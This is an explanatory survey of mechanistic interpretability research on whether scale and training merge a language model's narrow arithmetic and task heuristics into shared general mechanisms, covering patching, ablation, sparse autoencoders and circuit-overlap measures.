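# Whether scale and training consolidate a language model's heuristics into shared general mechanisms

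## What consolidation would mean and how it could be seen

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its builders choose the architecture and the training data, but nobody writes the procedures it uses to add two numbers or make a verb agree with its subject. Training produces those procedures by adjusting millions or billions of numerical parameters to improve the predictions. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what those procedures are.

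Researchers have found narrow rules in language models that each work on a small family of inputs, as well as mechanisms that handle a whole task or are shared across several. It is an open question whether larger models and longer training turn the narrow rules into shared mechanisms. Stating that question precisely requires some description of a model's internal parts.

### The parts of a transformer

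Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96), and each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. If h₀ is a token's vector on entry, the stream after layer L is

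h_L = h₀ + (everything that layers 1 to L have added).

The stream is a channel between layers and does no computing of its own. Later layers can use anything an earlier layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads move information between tokens. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", certain heads copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. The MLP block works on one token's vector at a time. It maps the vector onto a much larger set of units called neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the input. Each active neuron then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly it responds.

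How finely one divides the model matters a great deal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) analyzes models that have between 234 and 1,188 components, counting each attention head and each whole MLP block as one component. The same models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

A neuron rarely represents a single concept, and many respond strongly to several unrelated ones. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while it runs) that represent a recognisable concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes a component, which is a place where computation happens, from a feature, which is a hypothesis about a variable that the model uses.

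A circuit is the subset of a model's parts that causes its behaviour on a given task. To check a proposed circuit, researchers corrupt everything outside it and see whether the model still gives the same answer. Circuits rarely explain all of the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), puts the typical share at 60 to 80 per cent.

Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains. Researchers can study a series of checkpoints to watch a circuit form.

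### Ablation, patching and sparse autoencoders

Ablation means switching off part of a model to see what fails. Researchers replace the part's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs. If accuracy drops sharply, the model needed that part, but ablation alone does not show what the part does.

Patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Researchers first run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal values. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace one internal value with the corresponding saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the part of the model where the value was replaced carries information about which landmark is named. Both prompts are in English and about a location, so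 parts that deal only with those facts do not show up. The result holds only for the kind of prompt tested.

Patching and ablation can disagree about the same part. Suppose three heads each carry enough information to settle the answer. Patching any one of them may flip the output, while ablating any one changes nothing, because the other two suffice. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the two effects depend on different quantities, and that neither limits the other without further assumptions. Real models have this redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones, compensating for around 70 per cent of the resulting loss in one study. Overlapping rules would be redundant in much the same way, so a single ablation with no effect is weak evidence that the model has stopped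 using a rule. The choice of what to overwrite a part with also matters, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that a circuit's score is sensitive to such choices.

A sparse autoencoder finds features without researchers having to know in advance what to look for. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers then name each direction based on the texts that activate it. The method also works on large models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes work that found millions of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and steered the model by holding chosen features at fixed values.

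The dictionary of features that an autoencoder finds is partly an artefact of the method. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. They also describe absorption, in which a general feature such as "starts with S" fails to activate on the word "short" because a feature specific to "short" also encodes its first letter. Absorption can make one general feature look like a general feature with exceptions, plus many special-case features. Larger dictionaries also split features into finer ones. Counting narrow features is therefore a poor way to decide whether a model relies on narrow rules.

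### Remembered sums, rules of thumb and carrying

Suppose a network has to add two numbers below 100. It could store a table of all 10,000 sums. It could also use column addition with carrying, which needs only 200 facts (one for each pair of digits, with and without a carried 1) and a way to repeat the step. Column addition also works for numbers of any length.

A third method, between these two, combines several partial rules. For 38 + 47, one rule fires when the last digits are 8 and 7, and favours every answer ending in 5. Another fires when a number in the thirties is added to one in the forties, and favours every answer from 70 to 88. Together they leave 75 and 85 tied, because neither rule accounts for the carried 1. A finer rule, for the upper thirties with the upper forties, favours 80 to 88, so the network gets 85 without carrying.

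Each of those rules is a heuristic, a rule that gives a useful answer on a limited pattern of inputs. Models trained on ordinary text contain very similar rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in Meta's open model Llama 3 8B that activates on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. For "226 − 68 =", it raises the score of the right answer, 158, along with the scores of many wrong ones, and other neurons narrow the choice.

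Carrying, by contrast, is a general mechanism, meaning one internal procedure or format that works across many inputs or tasks. Transformers can learn it. In small two-layer models, Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that the first layer mostly adds digits in the same column, and the second determines where a one must carry and then carries it. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained small models on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, and most of the models exceeded 99.999 per cent accuracy. The models have about ten million parameters, too few to store a table of the ten billion different five-digit sums. The researchers used ablation and patching to trace how the models compute each carry and pass it along a run of columns.

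Consolidation occurs when a general mechanism that several tasks use replaces or absorbs many heuristics. Even a perfect carrying circuit is not enough on its own. Suppose the same network also totals prices and adds up times on a clock. If it has consolidated, it uses one carrying procedure for all of these tasks, with "carry at ten" or "carry at sixty" as a setting, and the old rules about thirties and forties have either become steps within that procedure or no longer affect the answer. If the old rules still contribute to the answer alongside the general procedure, consolidation is at best partial.

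Barez and colleagues use "consolidation" in another sense, for the stage of training when features that have already formed stop drifting. Many narrow rules could stabilize in this way without merging.

### Four outcomes as models grow

*Heuristics multiply.* A bigger network has more neurons, and training might use them to form more and finer rules, the way the rule for upper thirties and upper forties refined the rule before it. Accuracy would rise, and a large enough set of rules could match an algorithm's results on any finite test. Researchers looking inside the network would find more parts that each matter for a small range of inputs. Ablating one would damage performance on those inputs and little else, and different tasks would have largely separate circuits at the level of neurons.

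*The same algorithms persist at every size.* There would then be little to consolidate, because the small model would already have the general procedure. Patching would reveal the same steps in the same order, though perhaps in different heads or more of them. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found roughly this in Pythia, a family of open models with 154 checkpoints each. On the task with John and Mary, models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters use much the same method. They detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other one. Individual heads drop out during training and others take over their roles, but the method stays the same. However, the tasks were simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues suspect that harder ones could behave differently.

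*Tasks share parts but keep separate rules.* Two tasks can run through the same MLP block but use different neurons inside it. Overlap between their circuits would then be high when researchers count whole components and low when they count neurons. Li and Subramani found that pattern in models of two to four billion parameters, so sharing components does not by itself show that tasks share a procedure. Overlap at a finer grain can mislead too. In the models that Quirke and colleagues trained on both addition and subtraction, single nodes (a head or MLP block at one token position) take part in both operations, but they compute digit sums and digit differences in parallel.

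*One procedure takes over many tasks.* This is consolidation proper. The tasks would still overlap when researchers looked at individual neurons and features instead of whole components. Damaging the procedure would hurt all the tasks together, but so would damaging anything else they all depend on. Swapping intermediate results between tasks would give stronger evidence. If adding prices and adding times use the same carrying procedure, a carry taken from the first computation should work when researchers insert it into the second. As the procedure develops across checkpoints, the old heuristics should matter less.

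A single model need not give the same verdict everywhere. Its grammar might rest on one persistent algorithm while its arithmetic piles up rules.

### Why the difference matters

Some people expect general problem-solving ability to appear suddenly. In *A central AI alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Nate Soares argues that systems can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully from many kinds of training, just as many different sums about apples rest on the same laws of arithmetic. He expects a system's ability to leap at some point far beyond what it was trained on (the "sharp left turn"). Inside a network, this would most naturally look like one procedure taking over from many heuristics. If heuristics multiply instead, one would expect progress to be piecemeal, with gaps.

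### Eight tests

Researchers can come at the question from eight directions, and each leaves something open.

- Inside one task, they can take arithmetic apart neuron by neuron and see whether the pieces amount to rules or to an algorithm. This is the most direct way to catch a heuristic. It cannot reveal whether other tasks use the same machinery.
- Across tasks, they can measure overlap, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 20 parts with 10 in common score 10/30, or 0.33. They can also measure specificity: how much more a task suffers from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's. Neither number reveals what the shared parts do.
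- With the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading which concepts a model is ready to put into words, they can swap one concept for another in mid-computation and see whether many tasks follow the change. Success points to a common format. Separate rules could still operate on that format.
- Through training, they can compare checkpoints of one network. No other test can show a heuristic losing its role as something more general gains one, but a circuit found before the model can do the task means little.
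- Across model sizes, they can look for the same circuit in small and large models. That restricts them to tasks the small model can do, which are the tasks where a large model has least need of anything new.
- Across languages, they can ask whether a concept has one feature or a separate feature for each language, and whether larger models share more. A shared concept is still some way short of a shared procedure.
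- Before and after reasoning training, which makes a model reason at length before it answers, they can compare the internals with those of the base model, the version that has only been through pretraining on text. This can help separate new machinery from new use of old machinery. It cannot show what pretraining had already consolidated unless earlier checkpoints exist too.
- After reasoning training on one subject, such as mathematics, they can test the model on others. A general mechanism predicts that the gains carry over. So does a general habit, such as checking one's work, and test scores alone cannot tell the two apart.

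## Telling a set of rules from an algorithm inside one task: arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B gets 97 per cent of additions right when both numbers lie between 0 and 300, but they argue that it has no addition algorithm. A table of stored sums, a set of overlapping rules or column addition with carrying could each produce such a score. To tell these methods apart, researchers have to look inside the model or find inputs on which the methods give different results.

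### Following 226 − 68 through the model

Nikankin and colleagues used prompts of four tokens: a number, an operator, a second number and an equals sign. Llama 3 8B has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it receives 226 as one token rather than three digits and has to produce 158 in one step. The researchers kept only prompts that the model answered correctly.

They began by patching "226 − 68 =" with values from unrelated prompts such as "21 + 17 =", one attention head or MLP block at a time. If P is a probability before the replacement and P* the same probability after it, the importance of that part is

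E = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ].

The score rises when the replacement makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely. Averaged over 100 prompts per operator, the score identified very few attention heads: six each for addition, subtraction and division, and 20 for multiplication. Three heads serve all four operators. One copies the first number to the final position, another copies the operator, and the third copies the second number.

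The MLP blocks do the rest of the computation. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the answer off the residual stream at each layer and position. The classifiers succeeded only at the final position, and only from about layer 16 of 32 onwards. In those later layers, 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5 per cent) are enough to preserve most of the behaviour.

The researchers recorded neurons' activity for every pair of numbers, and many neurons showed a recognizable pattern. Some fire when one of the numbers or the result falls in a certain range. Others fire when it leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number, or has certain digits in certain places. A few fire when the two numbers are equal. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers mostly pass information to later layers, while neurons that respond to the result often raise the scores of matching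 answers directly.

For 226 − 68, the neuron mentioned earlier boosts results between 150 and 180. Suppose a second neuron boosts answers ending in 8 and a third boosts answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. (Both types are in the researchers' catalogue, but these two neurons are made up for illustration.) Then 158 gets three boosts. The candidates 168 and 178 get two because they have the wrong remainder, 161 gets two because it has the wrong last digit, and 128 gets two because it is out of range. The model outputs 158 without borrowing a ten. A real model uses hundreds of neurons, whose boosts differ in strength, but Nikankin and colleagues claim that the principle is the same, and they call it a bag of heuristics.

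### How much the neurons explain

The circuit of heads and MLP blocks has a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four operators. Faithfulness here is

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing)),

where NL is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score that any token receives, and "nothing" means that the researchers have overwritten every part with its average. This is a proxy for accuracy and a generous one. If the right answer scores 19 and a wrong one scores 20, NL is 0.95 although the model gets the sum wrong.

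The researchers then matched neurons to rules automatically, counting a match when at least 60 per cent of a neuron's strongest inputs fitted the rule. By this standard, 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator implement at least one rule. The catalogue of rules includes ranges of several lengths, eleven divisors and many digit patterns, so some of these matches are probably loose.

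Switching off neurons (ablation) gives better evidence. If one procedure handled all sums, switching off the neurons assigned to the rule "the first number is even" should reduce accuracy about equally for even and odd first numbers. Nikankin and colleagues tested each type of heuristic this way, using 100 prompts that fitted the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by 29 points on average, from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on the others. Most answers stayed correct because other rules still contributed to them. When the researchers instead switched off neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a given prompt, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply.

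In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total towards the correct answer. The model's mistakes therefore don't seem to come from a shortage of rules. A bag of heuristics could improve if training better tuned how much each heuristic contributes, even without adding new rules.

The researchers repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Llama 3 70B got 99 per cent of multiplications right, against 84 per cent for the smaller Llama, and switching off the relevant heuristics lowered its accuracy in the same way. This is some evidence that scale improves the heuristics rather than replacing them, although the researchers were looking for heuristics in both models.

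### Rules during training

If an algorithm replaces heuristics during training, the change should be visible in checkpoints. Nikankin and colleagues looked for it in Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 (the earliest checkpoint they judged good enough at arithmetic) to the last, at step 143,000. The final model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually over this period. At each earlier checkpoint, the neurons that were also in the final model already accounted for 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution, on average. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The heuristics were present from early on, and no competing mechanism appeared before or after them.

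However, Pythia-6.9B is a poor model for testing whether a general procedure eventually replaces heuristics, because it is bad at arithmetic. Even at the end of training, it gets only 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right on these prompts. Its 75 per cent on division overstates its ability, because half of the division problems have the answer 0. If a general procedure replaces heuristics only in models that become good at arithmetic, this experiment would have missed it. Small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) do switch to a general procedure long after memorising their training examples, a phenomenon known as grokking.

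Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, studied the order in which models learn shortcuts. They trained two existing models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, to multiply numbers with three to five digits, using between 6,480 and 64,800 examples. They put spaces between the digits to make each one a separate token. Both models got the first and last digits of the product right more than 95 per cent of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits dropped to about 10 per cent on the harder problems. This U-shaped pattern of accuracy appeared with every size of training set.

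To explain it, they measured how well each subset of the input digits predicts a given output digit. They set all the other input digits to zero, multiplied, and counted how often that output digit still came out right. In 48 × 39 = 1872, the final 2 depends only on 8 × 9, so a rule that uses two digits always gets it right. The 7 depends on 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the 7 carried over from 8 × 9 = 72, so no two-digit rule is reliable for it. The accuracy of the best rules that use few digits follows the same U-shape as the models' accuracy. Deng and colleagues conclude that models first learn rules that need few digits and move on to rules with more digits when errors remain.

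That order fits the gradual build-up in Pythia, but Deng and colleagues inferred it from accuracy and did not trace it inside the networks. An error-prone version of long multiplication would also do worst on the middle digits, where the most products and carries are added together. Deng and colleagues also found that the models learned "a + b + 15" about as easily as "a + b", which they take as a sign that the models map symbols to symbols without regard to meaning. But a model that really could add would also have little trouble adding 15.

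### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network with 30 million features to imitate the model's MLP layers, traced how the features affected one another on a given prompt, and checked the result by changing those features in the original model. They report satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including addition problems.

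For 36 + 59, the model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum: features for "add something near 57" lead to "something near 36 plus something near 60" and then to "the sum is near 92". The other finds the exact last digit, using a feature that works like an entry in a lookup table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The features they traced did not carry out those steps, so a model's own account of its method is no better evidence of that method than its score is.

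The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that contains no visible sum, which suggests that the model has more than a well-organized bag of heuristics. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes, so the model predicts that it will end at minute 45. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

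A rule can therefore cover few numbers and still be used in many contexts. The 6-plus-9 feature covers one entry in the table of single-digit sums, but the model uses it for citations, astronomical tables and plain sums. We would expect consolidation to produce this kind of sharing. We would also expect it to replace many entries with a single procedure, which has not happened here. Examining a finished model also can't show whether citations once had their own rules.

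### Numbers on a helix

Neurons and features are the parts that compute. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the other end and asked how a model represents the numbers themselves. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the vector for a number a is close to

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

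The nine values in the bracket are the number itself and two coordinates for its position on each of four circles. The matrix C maps those values into the model's much longer vector. The circle with T = 10 is like a dial with ten marks, where 38 and 48 both fall on 8. The circle with T = 100 has a separate mark for every number from 0 to 99.

The model adds by turning these dials. For 38 + 47, the ten-mark dial starts at 8, turns on by 7 and stops at 5, because 15 marks is one and a half turns. The hundred-mark dial stops at 85. Neither dial has to carry a 1 to the other. If the model can read the hundred-mark dial only roughly, the ten-mark dial still gives the last digit. Claude 3.5 Haiku splits the work in much the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name other researchers had given to a similar method in small networks trained on modular addition.

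Their tests support the helix representation more strongly than the algorithm. In GPT-J, they replaced the real vector for a number with its fitted helix and measured how much this restored the score of the right answer. The real vector restored 8.34 units, the helix 7.21, and a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions 6.13. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for the two numbers to the final position. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer.

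Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 perform the rotation. They suspect the layers use an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but did not find it in the network. They also accept that the Clock may be one method among several, since the helix for the sum matters less in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. The helix did worse than the statistical summary for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the models' representations of numbers probably have further structure that those tasks use.

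### A wave seen through one neuron

For much of addition, the account that describes thousands of separate rules is compatible with the one that describes a single geometric operation. Suppose a neuron reads the five-mark dial and responds according to cos(2π(s − 3)/5), where s is the sum. The value is 1 when s leaves a remainder of 3, about 0.31 when the remainder is 2 or 4, and negative otherwise. If the neuron fires only above 0.5, it responds to 3, 8, 13, 18 and so on, and an observer would classify it as the rule "result leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5". A neuron that reads the hundred-mark dial in the same way responds to one broad range of numbers, such as 65 to 95, and would count as a range heuristic.

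*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar idea in terms of digits. A neuron for remainders may be part of a circuit for the units digit, and a neuron for results from 200 to 290 may be part of a circuit for higher digits. The evidence comes from a small exploratory look at individual neurons.

Much stronger evidence comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?", and similar ones about weekdays and hours. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February, even though it represents months on a circle of twelve and could in principle answer by moving six places round it. When the researchers took the internal result of "6 + 8 =" at layer 18 and inserted it into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer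 "February". For months, such swaps worked about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly without interference. Across all three kinds of question, they worked at least 40 per cent of the time.

The addition depends on 28 neurons in the MLP block of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that block. They form clusters that each compute the sum modulo a different period. The model uses these neurons in all four tasks (plain sums, months, weekdays and hours). Feucht and colleagues could also steer the answers about months with directions found using only plain sums, but they had to amplify the signal tenfold, which suggests that something else also influences the answer.

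At least for addition in this model, the bag of heuristics and the helix largely describe one mechanism at two levels. Individual neurons look like rules about ranges and remainders, but together they form a procedure that works for many pairs of numbers and for four tasks, which makes it a general mechanism in the sense used here. Finding many rule-like neurons therefore does not show that a model lacks a general mechanism. This account does not cover all of arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found division neurons that each promote a handful of unrelated results, which a helix would not produce, and about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it.

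### Digits, words and code

A procedure for addition should work no matter how the problem is written. Two studies from 2026 tested whether models use the same neurons for different formats, and their results at first seem to conflict.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models with one to eight billion parameters the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, using only problems the model got right, and then selected the neurons that all three rankings shared. The 8-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction when they preserved 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and replaced the other late MLP neurons with their averages, but it lost that performance when they removed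 the shared neurons.

They then took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97 per cent of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication, while copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none. However, the copied activity comes from a run that had already solved the same problem, so copying it may simply transfer the answer. The experiment shows that the formats share neurons for producing the answer, but not that they share a way of working it out. Only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons received exactly the same heuristic labels in all three formats, although the labels overlapped well above chance.

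de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian number words. For each format they took the 1 per cent of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect on the model's answers, right or wrong, and measured the overlap with the set for digits.

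| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 between sets of equal size means they share about a quarter of their neurons. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is well above chance. Models with more overlap were better at English number words (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish ones (0.58), but the trend for Italian was not statistically significant. On individual problems, a model almost always failed when it barely used its digit circuit, and succeeded more often, though far from always, when it did use it.

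The studies' designs explain much of the disagreement. Naganna and colleagues looked only at successes, and only at late layers, where the model is already producing an answer. De Varda and colleagues included failures and counted neurons in every layer, and some of those neurons presumably turn words into quantities. Both sets of results would follow if a model had one mechanism for addition but often failed to route number words to it. This remains a guess because, as De Varda and colleagues point out, their circuits are lists of neurons and don't show what the neurons compute.

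### Inputs that separate the mechanisms

The most common mistake in this area is to infer a model's mechanism from its score. Scores depend heavily on the test. GPT-J gets 80.5 per cent of additions right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiment but 23 per cent in that of Nikankin and colleagues, who used numbers up to 300 and left out the instructions that Kantamneni and Tegmark added to their prompts. Even a score of 99 per cent is weak evidence of the mechanism if a set of rules and an algorithm would give the same answer to most of the test problems.

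44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, and 44,445 + 55,555 is 100,000. Changing one digit at the far right changes every digit of the answer, because a carry has to travel through four columns that each add up to nine. Column addition handles this by repeating the same step. Rules about rough size and last digits would get the size about right and the last digit exactly right, but would not determine the digits between. Two random digits add up to nine one time in ten, so four such columns in a row occur in about one in 10,000 random sums. A model could fail on every one of them with no visible effect on its average accuracy. A test that groups sums by the length of the carry would expose the failure. It would be most informative for models that read numbers digit by digit, which Nikankin and colleagues caution might work differently from the ones they studied.

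Feucht and colleagues used separating inputs of this kind to test how a model calculates with calendar months. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so if the model moved around a circle of twelve, its internal result would be the same for both. When the researchers copied each internal result into a plain addition problem, the model produced different numbers, which rules out the circle at that stage.

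Low scores can mislead in the same way. Llama-3.1-8B often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong. Feucht and colleagues took months questions that the model had answered incorrectly and copied the internal result into an addition problem. In 63 per cent of these swaps, the model gave the correct sum (30, in this example). In those cases the general mechanism had added correctly, but the model had failed to convert the sum into a month (30 into June).

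## Measuring whether different tasks use the same components

Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for problems about months, weekdays and hours, which is not very surprising because they all require addition. To count as consolidation, the sharing would have to extend to tasks with no obvious step in common. To test for this, researchers find a circuit for each of several tasks, count the components the circuits share, and then damage one task's circuit to see how performance on the other tasks changes.

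### Overlap, chance and cross-ablation

Finding a circuit starts with a score for every part of the model. Patching each part in turn would give the most direct score, but that takes a separate run per part, and a model can have several hundred thousand neurons. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced a faster estimate called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Like patching, it uses pairs of prompts, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", which call for "are" and "is". The score of a part c is roughly

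score(c) = (activity of c on the altered prompt − activity of c on the original) × average gradient,

where the gradient measures how fast the model's answer changes as c's activity changes. The average covers several blends of the two prompts, because an answer can be insensitive to a small nudge and still change under a large one. Researchers then keep the highest-scoring parts, perhaps the top 10 per cent.

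The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index (J), the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Suppose two circuits have 100 components each and share 78 of them. Each circuit then has 22 components of its own, so there are 122 in all, and J = 78/122 = 0.64. A paper could also report this overlap as 78 per cent, so it helps to check which measure a paper uses.

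Some overlap arises by chance. Two random picks of 100 components from 1,000 share about 10 of the 190 distinct components picked, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.05. More generally, two random picks of k components from n have an index of about k/(2n − k). Choosing n is difficult because a method may favor one type of component. If it picks almost nothing but MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 of them, any two circuits will overlap heavily. A fair baseline therefore picks at random from components of the same type.

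Ablation then tests whether a circuit belongs to its task in particular. Let D(A, B) be the number of percentage points that accuracy on task A loses when researchers ablate task B's circuit. The specificity gap for A is

D(A, A) − the average of D(A, B) over all the other tasks B.

If removing addition's own circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 20 points on average, the gap is 40. A gap near zero means addition depends no more on the circuit found for it than on the other tasks' circuits.

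Measuring how much circuits overlap can't replace testing how well they reproduce a model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits often reproduced a model's behaviour better than circuits from an earlier version of the method, although both kinds overlapped heavily with reference circuits found by direct patching.

### Names and coloured objects

The best-known evidence for reuse comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). They studied GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 OpenAI model with 384 attention heads, on two tasks. The first was the task with John and Mary. The second lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

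They used path patching, which replaces a head's output but lets the change reach only chosen later parts of the model. They worked backward from the answer, looking first for the heads that influence it directly, then the heads that influence those, and so on. They patched only attention heads for these two tasks, so their circuits leave out the MLP blocks.

The model handles both tasks in similar stages. Early heads detect a word that occurs twice, either a name or the object that appears in both the list and the question. Late heads, called mover heads, copy a word from the prompt into the answer. The processing between these stages differs. For names, three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and a "negative mover" head lowers that name's score directly. For colours, three "content gatherer" heads steer the mover heads towards the right object. When the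 researchers blocked these three from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, about what guessing among three colours would give.

Merullo and colleagues report that the circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78 per cent. Of the other seven, four are specific to names and three to colours, so 32 must be the number of heads that appear in at least one circuit, which makes 0.78 a Jaccard index. Randomly chosen sets of heads of the same sizes would share about two heads, for an index of 0.04.

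Overlap was much lower for two tasks that the researchers expected to work differently. Completing a range of years used 18 components, four of which were also in the circuit for colours and three in the circuit for names. Naming a country's capital used 16, of which four were in both. These overlaps correspond to Jaccard indices of roughly 0.1 or less.

Merullo and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on the colour task. The model always answers with one of the three colours, but picks the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. Its inhibition heads are active but spread their attention over all three colours, including the right one. The researchers forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and every answer that had been right stayed right. Accuracy was 81.5 per cent when they changed only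 the inhibition heads and 78.1 per cent when they changed only the negative mover head.

The jump in accuracy is limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because the researchers had to know the wrong answers to point the heads at them. The mover heads' behaviour is better evidence. Their attention to the wrong colours dropped by an average of 8.7 points, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the circuit for names. The inhibition and mover heads therefore seem to form a mechanism that works the same way on names and colours when it gets the right input. GPT-2 Medium does not supply that input on its own. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question refers to arrives too late, after the layers that contain the inhibition heads.

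### Sequences and strings

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared three closely related tasks in GPT-2 Small: continuing a series of numerals, number words or months. Removing any one of four attention heads reduced performance on every task by 28 to 79 per cent. One of the four promotes the next item in a series. Given "August", it promotes "eighth" and "ninth", so it seems to treat a month as a position in a list.

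Another of the four heads only detects repeated tokens. Lan and colleagues don't consider it specific to sequences, and their prompts contained a lot of repetition. But removing it hurt performance on number words more than removing any of the other heads. So three related tasks can all depend on a head that doesn't contribute to what they have in common.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a small model with 58 million parameters on ten string operations, such as copying or reversing a string. They looked for circuits among individual activations and ran the model with all activations outside a circuit fixed at their averages. Most pairs of circuits had an overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last symbols had an overlap of 0.42, compared with about 0.09 for randomly chosen sets of activations of the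 same size.

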